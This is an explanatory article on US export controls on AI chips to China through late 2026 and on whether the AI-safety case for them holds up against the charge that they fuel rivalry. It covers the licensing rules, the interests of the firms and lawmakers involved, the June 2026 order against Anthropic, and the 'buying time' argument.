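# AI Safety Arguments for Chip Export Controls on China, and the Charge That They Fuel Rivalry

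## What the chip controls restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Many people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe support the restrictions, expecting them to slow a competitor and leave more time to make AI safe. Critics say the restrictions harden the rivalry between the two countries, push China to build its own chip industry, and prevent cooperation on dangers both face. "Chip controls" here means US export rules on AI chips, on the machines that make them and, since November 2026, on some remote use of them. The rules have changed often, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening.

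### AI chips and compute

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding big grids of numbers. AI chips, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia sells for data centres, can do many of these operations at once, which ordinary processors cannot.

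Compute is the amount of calculation available for training and running AI models. The compute for a single training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the share of that speed the chips keep up in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, supply about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A developer with half as many chips must train for twice as long, train less, or find a more efficient method. Developers also use compute for experiments and for inference, which means running the finished model for users.

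AI development depends on more than compute. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and a developer can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists distillation, theft, purchases through intermediaries and foreign releases as ways for a well-funded actor to get a substitute for a model that its owner withholds. But advanced chips are easier to restrict than algorithms, because they are physical objects that very few factories can make, while algorithms are easy to copy and hard to stop at a border. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the controls rest on the premise that chips are the chokepoint for AI, so whoever has the best ones will advance fastest. Chatham House, a British policy institute, thinks the technology has outgrown that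 premise. The two sides' gains and losses are usually expressed as a lead, which is the number of months by which one side's best models precede equivalent models on the other side.

### The firms that make the chips

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. AMD, another American company, is its main rival in the open market, and Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres. None of these companies manufactures its own chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the leading designs, and Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States are well behind.

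TSMC in turn depends on a small group of equipment makers. The hardest step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells lithography machines that use it. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it working. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory.

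Washington can restrict the supply because all of these firms are in the United States or in countries friendly to it. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make abroad using American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, so TSMC cannot make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer without coming under US rules. For lithography, Washington has relied more on persuasion. The Dutch government has never licensed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan added their own licence requirements for some less advanced equipment.

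### How a licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), the Act lets BIS issue a rule without first publishing a draft for comment, so a rule can take effect the day it is published.

The seller has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it, because any of these can trigger a licence requirement. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organisations to which exports need a licence, even where other organisations in the same country could receive the same goods without one. A seller that needs a licence applies for it, and BIS decides together with other departments, so the requirement is not in itself a ban.

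An applicant's chance of getting a licence depends on the review policy attached to the requirement. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses by default, which for most sellers is close to a ban. Under "case-by-case review", BIS weighs each application with no stated presumption either way. A change in review policy can therefore make a nearly unobtainable chip obtainable while the licence requirement stays in place, as happened with Nvidia's H200 in January 2026.

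The main technical measure for chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter, less precise numbers.

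The controls on chipmaking equipment use the same licensing system but target China's ability to make its own AI chips. Neither kind of control long covered remote access, the renting of computing power on chips located in another country. A Chinese company that rents a cluster in Malaysia never receives the chips themselves. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014, well before companies rented thousands of GPUs to train language models.

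### From the first rule to the H200

BIS issued the first of the chip rules on 7 October 2022. It required licences for chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. The rule also covered equipment for making advanced processors and memory, and it stopped Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept the processing speed of the originals but cut the data exchange rate to below the limit.

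In October 2023 BIS closed that route. It dropped the data exchange test and judged chips on TPP and performance density, which is TPP relative to the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's processing performance but more memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from its memory. The H20 is therefore better suited to running a model than to training one.

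The law firm King & Spalding lists two more rules, from October and December 2024, as forerunners of the 2025 regime. The October rule let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for every shipment. The December rule extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more types of equipment, and BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List at the same time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the widest rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last week of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule, as it is usually known, introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled the weights of certain advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained model). It sorted countries into tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries could qualify for a general authorisation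 to build data centres abroad, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to start, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to rule on the legal standing of the press release that had announced the change, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review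 on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China were legal, then blocked, then allowed again within four months. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence for them, and Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion, largely for stock and purchase commitments. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. BIS published no new threshold during these changes. The H20 was below the limits in the regulations, and BIS had imposed the licence requirement by writing to Nvidia.

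In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip. BIS put this into regulation on 15 January 2026. The rule moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review when they are exported from the United States to users in China. It applies to chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The table compares those limits with the makers' published specifications.

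| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Memory bandwidth, GB/s (approx.) | Against the January 2026 limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | below both |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | below both |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | below both |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | just below both |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | above both |

An exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume of that product sold for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips before export, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The administration also put a 25% tariff on these chips, according to Chatham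 House. The Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance had a chance to comment, through Nvidia, on conditions that the Commerce Department proposed for chip sales in early 2026, according to The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026).

The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China, so on paper a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in its own data centre in Johor. If it rented computing power from a Malaysian operator instead, the 2009 opinion still applied and nobody needed a licence for the service.

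### The November 2026 rule on remote access

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case. It filed the rule on 16 November 2026, days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. BIS documents now use "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's terminology.

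"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is about 760 H200s, or roughly a thirteenth of the ten-thousand-chip cluster in the example above. Data centres that share their workloads as a single system count as one, so operators cannot get under the limit just by spreading a customer over several sites. Operators also need a licence if they buy the chips first and find Chinese customers later, because the rule covers a change of use after the original export, even if the operator had no part in that export.

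Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable, which is understandable given the 2009 opinion.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. This could be a large exemption for Chinese internet companies, since recommendation is a core part of their business and runs on much the same hardware as language models.

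The rule also requires a licence for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion to China. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS can add countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules. The rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and gives chip factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that a chip they are making for certain foreign designers falls outside the controls.

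The administration was openly divided over enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the agency's own rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a regulator's press release. The background was a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips. US authorities are investigating it over possible diversion of chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed and that the Commerce Department did not, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Trump said one side "wants to be friendly with China" and the other wants a "blowup", and called both views acceptable. The Commerce and Justice departments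 replied that Commerce had opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

### Bills before Congress

All of these rules rest on executive discretion, and a president can loosen them as quickly as BIS can write. Several bills would take some of that discretion away. The House of Representatives has passed one from Representative Michael Lawler, the Remote Access Security Act, which would write control over remote access into statute. Three others are further along than they were a few months ago:

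- The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in the places for which the government authorised them.
- The MATCH Act would press allies, the Netherlands and Japan above all, to match American restrictions on sales of equipment to Chinese chipmakers.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, and would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

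Their sponsors have tried to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. That effort was public by July 2026, when Beijing denounced it (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval the sponsors needed from the lawmakers negotiating the package. As of 5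 December 2026, none of the three is law.

### The official purposes

When BIS announced the 2022 rule, it argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning, and to commit human rights abuses. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule had a broader aim. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it was meant to keep adversaries from getting the inputs for advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The Trump administration dropped that rule as too bureaucratic but kept the goal of American "dominance" in AI.

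In January 2026 BIS cited maintaining US technological superiority as a reason for selling China more chips. In November it justified tighter controls by citing the danger that China could use rented compute to train and run models for military and intelligence work. The November rule's examples are weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. A hostile state might pursue any of these with AI that works as its operators intend. The examples do not include an AI system that its own developers fail to control, which is the danger that most worries the safety-minded supporters of the controls.

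## Who supports the controls, and for what reasons

Supporters of the chip controls include people who fear losing control of AI, people who want to limit Chinese power, and companies that may profit from the policy. In *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, siliconranch, who works on the controls and supports them, divides supporters into safety researchers, China hawks and protectionists, and admits to being somewhere between the researchers and the hawks.

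"Safety supporters" here means people who back the chip controls mainly to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. "China hawks" back them mainly to limit the power of the Chinese state. Many supporters have both motives, so what they have said is better evidence of their reasons than where they work.

### Safety supporters

The simplest safety argument is that the risk to humanity grows as more actors become able to build powerful AI, and chip controls slow that spread. The siliconranch essay accepts this argument but warns that it leaves open who should hold the technology, and that American researchers tend to assume, without noticing, that it should be their own country. The essay also concedes that the safety need to limit Chinese frontier models is "not immediately clear", because current models seem well below the danger threshold. On this view, the controls matter mainly because they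 affect who will own the chips when models do become dangerous.

Other safety supporters like the policy but dislike the rhetoric around it. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks an "aggressively adversarial framing" will lead to worse outcomes, and he objects to Amodei's commitment to racing.

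Some proposals deliberately mix motives. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that governments track advanced chips somewhat as they track nuclear material, to keep the chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. It also called for the United States to make more chips at home to compete with China.

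Anthropic is the most prominent company in favour of strict controls, and its position is harder to classify than its reputation suggests. Anthropic's *Policy*, an overview of the company's positions, discusses biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but proposes to address them with testing and disclosure duties for developers. It supports "strict export controls" on chips and chipmaking equipment because democracies should lead in AI and authoritarian governments could use it for surveillance and repression. That is much closer to the hawks' case than to siliconranch's, and a reader of the overview alone would take Anthropic for a fairly thoughtful China hawk. But Amodei has also argued that a longer lead would give more time for safety work, so the company has publicly given both reasons.

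### China hawks

Republicans and Democrats on the House Select Committee on China have pressed for the controls. In January 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, then its senior Democrat, said in Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) that he supported them because the Chinese Communist Party wants the best chips for its military, its surveillance state and its persecution of the Uyghurs. He and the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, had urged the Commerce Department to go ahead with the framework that became the AI Diffusion Rule. Michael Sobolik of the conservative Hudson Institute told Semafor that Washington "cannot allow Beijing to dominate artificial intelligence". Moolenaar was still calling on television for export control legislation in November 2026, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026).

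When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified on 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said "there will be a winner" in the race to control machine intelligence (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the country needs to "rein in unlimited development" of AI, which is closer to what safety supporters want. But she treated the chip controls as a separate matter, arguing that whatever people think of AI regulation, no American wants the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

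Policy institutes supply much of the detail. In an American Enterprise Institute commentary, *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire wants investigators to establish how many chips went to which data centres. He points out that American rules still let Chinese-owned firms in the United States buy AI chips without a licence.

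### Companies with something to gain

Chip controls can help American companies in two ways. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, face weaker Chinese competitors, and chip buyers in the United States have fewer rivals for a limited supply. The January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, explicitly protects those buyers through its conditions on H200 sales.

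OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have disagreed with Anthropic mostly about how to treat countries other than China. When the Trump administration asked for advice on AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested giving China leading American hardware, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). OpenAI proposed keeping a tiered system like the Diffusion Rule's but using it to spread American AI abroad. Google complained that the rule disproportionately burdened American cloud providers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already asked the administration to lift the limits on middle-tier countries such as Poland and India. Anthropic instead asked for a lower ceiling on what those countries could buy without review.

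These positions follow the companies' businesses fairly closely. Google and Microsoft rent out computing power worldwide, so they lose customers if sales to Poland are limited. In November 2025 Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers the chance to buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more doubtful. He told reporters in August 2025 that his instinct was that export controls do not work, because China can build its own factories or find other workarounds.

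The US government now has a commercial interest of its own, because it takes a cut of Nvidia's H20 and H200 sales. According to Phenomenal World, officials close to the technology industry see the controls as lost earnings.

### Nvidia and its allies

Nvidia has led the opposition. It attacked the Diffusion Rule as a threat to American competitiveness, and Huang personally lobbied Trump to allow H20 sales, arguing that America is better off if China depends on American chips. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, took his side in 2025. Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials took offence and told companies to avoid the H20.

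Opponents of the controls have also had allies in both parties. Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned the Biden administration against "draconian restrictions" in the Diffusion Rule. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

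Then a scandal weakened Nvidia's position. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies and Huang says he does not believe. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that on the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports. Moolenaar said the affair "shines a whole new light" on Huang's opposition to export controls (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). The chip bills were already in the defence package, but the new urgency came from concerns about espionage and smuggling. Safety supporters may soon get laws they have wanted for years, for reasons that have little to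 do with AI safety.

Trump supported Huang and said he had felt very strongly about his reinstatement, which Nvidia's board approved after 11 days, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government", according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary first published in *Fortune*. At the December hearing, Huang conceded that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also appears to have changed his mind about legislation. Senator Jim Banks, the sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his earlier bill and asked why Huang now supported it. Nvidia has less to lose than before because it has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue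 from China, although it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from weaker chips, as Faisal reported.

### Funding, jobs and joint authorship

People who support the controls on safety grounds and people who work on China policy have shared funders and employers, and have sometimes written together. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that has prioritized preventing AI catastrophe for about a decade, gave $55 million in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's researchers later published some of the most detailed early proposals for controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

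CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had worked on extinction risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. In 2021 the commission urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Matheny worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022, then became head of RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023. Matheny was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, until December 2023.

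Others have made similar moves. Saif Khan wrote about chip controls at CSET and joined the National Security Council in 2021. Tarun Chhabra also went from CSET to the council, where he worked on the controls, and then to Anthropic, where he runs national security policy. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, which also works on chip controls, and became a trustee of Anthropic's trust in 2025. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company in 2025.

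In January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and a leading China hawk, wrote a *Wall Street Journal* article urging Trump to strengthen the chip controls. A year later Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group run by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one. The group's aims include AI safeguards and chip controls.

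Some critics infer from this that people worried about extinction used CSET and the White House to write their concerns into the October 2022 rule. Such people did hold relevant jobs while officials drafted the rule, and they had called for something like it. But the published record does not show what they argued inside the government or whose arguments decided the matter. China hawks could also have reached the policy independently, since the first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chipmakers and pressed the Dutch to withhold ASML's best machines.

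The evidence that safety-minded staff in Washington adopted hawkish views to protect their careers is mostly hearsay. CSET's published work does not fit that explanation very well. In 2023 Helen Toner, one of its directors, co-wrote a *Foreign Affairs* essay arguing that Americans overrated Chinese AI and should not let fear of China stop them from regulating their own.

AI safety funding seems to have helped build the expertise behind the controls. It is harder to judge whether the controls would have happened without it. The hawks' reasons were probably enough on their own, though the rules might have come later and been less precise.

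### Four cases that separate the motives

All three motives lead to much the same policy while Washington is tightening the controls and China is trying to catch up, but to different policies in other circumstances.

| Case | Lowering catastrophic risk | Containing the Chinese state | Commercial advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China accepts a verified pause in frontier development | Take the deal and adapt the controls to it | Keep the controls, since chips have other military and police uses | Frontier developers lose new products; chip sellers may regain a market |
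| Washington trades the controls for other concessions | Object, unless the concessions reduce AI risk | Object to almost any trade | Chip sellers gain; developers face stronger rivals |
| The US spends its lead on faster development | Most of the benefit disappears | The policy is working | The policy is working |
| Chinese firms may rent chips but not own them | Acceptable if someone can monitor and cut off dangerous use | Object, since China still gets the models | Cloud companies gain; developers face stronger rivals |

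Nobody has yet had to choose whether to accept a verified pause, in which each side can check that the other has stopped. Some safety groups want such an agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction from AI since the early 2000s, published a draft treaty in 2025 under which the United States and China would limit training and keep chips in monitored facilities. Scott told the December hearing that "sitting this race out is not an option". He was not talking about a verified pause, but he seems unlikely to accept one. Mowshowitz reads Amodei as ruling out a real slowdown because others will go ahead regardless. A verified pause would remove that objection, so by that reasoning Amodei ought to accept one.

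The US government has already used the controls as a trade concession. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended licence requirements to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. The administration suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, International Trade Insights (2025) reported, and the Federal Register (2025) notice scheduled its return for the day after the suspension ended. The deal covered matters such as tariffs, rare earths and soybeans, and the United States got nothing in it that would make AI safer. Lutnick had likewise linked the H20 sales to a deal over Chinese magnets. Former officials from Trump's first term and other security experts wrote to Lutnick that those sales were a "strategic misstep" that endangered America's economic and military edge, according to Phenomenal World. This is a hawk's objection, and although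 a safety supporter could have signed the letter, they would also have had to say what the United States should accept in exchange, since a good enough safety agreement would justify selling some chips.

The third case, in which the United States uses its lead to go faster, divides the coalition most. Scott asked for American "dominance for generations to come". Anthropic wants democracies to "build and maintain a lead" and to adopt AI faster than authoritarian countries, but it also asks for legal duties on developers, including itself. Mowshowitz backs the controls but opposes racing. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the race would be between him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and that they could work something out. That assumes the other American developers and the government would go along, which the hawks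 in Congress have not promised to do.

siliconranch suggests that the United States bar all chip sales to China but give Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous workloads. The provider would keep the chips and could cut a customer off, while Chinese firms could still build ordinary products. siliconranch admits that Beijing would probably find this condescending. The idea has little support in Congress, where the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. McGuire welcomes the November 2026 rule for closing a "major loophole" in remote access, while the *Fortune* commentary complains that the rule governs the hardware and leaves renting unaddressed. Both are partly right. The rule covers large rentals through the chips in the data centre, but it requires a licence rather than imposing the prohibition McGuire describes. The rule's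 supporters want to restrict the renting that siliconranch would use as a safety valve.

In the cases on record, the government and most of Congress have followed the hawkish or commercial motive. This doesn't make the safety supporters insincere, but their reasons have not yet decided the outcome when the motives conflicted.

### The charge that safety language serves company interests

Nvidia and its allies have long suggested that Anthropic talks about danger to protect its business. When Anthropic described chip smuggling in 2025, including by a woman who hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Huang's later admission to the Senate weakened that reply. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it stoked fear to get rules that would hurt its competitors. James Lewis, in a commentary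 for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), suggests that the company uses grave threats as publicity, though he allows that its leaders may believe what they say.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls. Chinese developers give away capable models that compete with Claude, and the controls make those models harder to train. Anthropic also asks the government to stop distillation of American models, which would directly protect its product, and says that democracies must adopt AI faster, which means recommending the kind of product it sells.

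Several facts count against the charge, however. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so Anthropic does not obviously gain financially from arguing with Nvidia in public. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic has also backed safety laws in California, New York and Illinois that apply to it, although a large company can bear the cost of such laws more easily than a small one. People who do not sell AI models, including Mowshowitz, also support the chip controls.

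Nvidia's interest is at least as plain as Anthropic's, since it opposed rules that stopped it from selling its product. Dismissing arguments from any company with an interest would rule out both. It is more useful to discount what each company says on questions where it holds the evidence and gains from the answer, such as how much Chinese developers benefit from distillation, in Anthropic's case, or where its chips end up, in Nvidia's.

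### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls, the same kind of authority behind the chip rules. Anthropic could not reliably identify users' nationalities, so it shut down both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

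The government's reasons remain unclear. It sent the order in an unpublished letter, much as it had used a letter to stop Nvidia's H20 sales a year earlier. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes competing accounts. One is that another company had reported a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that alarmed officials. Another, from a single-source report, is that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access. Anthropic says that nobody raised the China issue with it, and that the jailbreak it reviewed found only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

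Anthropic says in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard. Its technical defence is awkward for a supporter of chip controls, though. Hoefer distinguishes two tests for controlling a model: whether it adds to what an adversary can already do, and whether it has a dangerous capability, regardless of what else is available. Anthropic relied on the first. Opponents of chip controls similarly argue that China can get its computing power elsewhere, and Anthropic is not persuaded by them.

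The order also shows how poorly export law fits a safety purpose, because it restricted access by citizenship. Even if Mythos could help someone attack a power grid, the order as written would have let an American criminal keep access while cutting off a Canadian safety researcher at Anthropic. The models went offline for everyone only because the company had no practical way to comply more narrowly.

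Lewis says the US government then removed the controls as abruptly as it had imposed them, and thinks the episode gave foreign customers good reason to doubt American suppliers. Cybersecurity experts had written to the government asking it to reverse course, but it is not publicly known whether they or anyone else persuaded it to do so.

Safety supporters did not create this tool by campaigning for chip controls. Export law has covered software for decades, and BIS could have written the same letter even if nobody had ever restricted an H100. But the episode suggests that safety supporters cannot control how the tool is used. The most safety-minded of the large developers, with former national security officials on its staff, learned of the order when it arrived. Six months earlier, the same administration had opened H200 sales to China over the objections of both safety supporters and hawks.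 The bills in the defence package cover chips and chipmaking machines, so they would not provide the statutory process that Anthropic asked for in June.

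## The argument that controls buy time for safety

The main safety case for the chip controls is that they buy time. Developers in a close race feel they cannot stop to test a system properly, but a large lead gives them time to do so. On this argument, the controls lengthen the US lead, and American developers can then use part of it to make AI safe. Dario Amodei made this case in February 2025, in an interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that for safety and still be in front.

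### The five premises

In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. Chip controls slow the development of AI in China.
2. Slower Chinese development lengthens the US lead.
3. With a longer lead, American developers can spend time on safety without falling behind.
4. They will spend it that way, by choice or because the law makes them.
5. The gain in safety outweighs any added hostility between the two countries and any cooperation the controls prevent.

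The first two premises are empirical. Researchers can count chips and compare models, but they must also estimate how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. The third is mostly arithmetic once the size of the lead is known, though it depends on how fast the follower moves while the leader is going slowly. The fourth is a prediction about how a few American companies, Congress and the president will behave. The fifth combines a prediction about the Chinese government's behaviour with a judgement about how to weigh one danger against another. Evidence for the first two premises gives little support to the fourth, because proof that the controls have set China back a year would not be a reason to think that anyone will use the year well.

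Doubts about the first four premises compound, because each premise depends on the one before. Someone who is 80% confident in each, given the earlier ones, should be only about 41% confident (0.8 to the fourth power) that the controls buy any safety. A 41% chance of lowering the risk of a catastrophe could still be well worth having if the downsides are small, which is why the fifth premise matters so much.

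The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the lead will exist when dangerous systems arrive. Amodei granted in the ChinaTalk interview that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he called that "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. Someone who expects slower progress has less reason to support the controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* likewise ties the case for tight controls to the belief that AI far beyond human ability is close.

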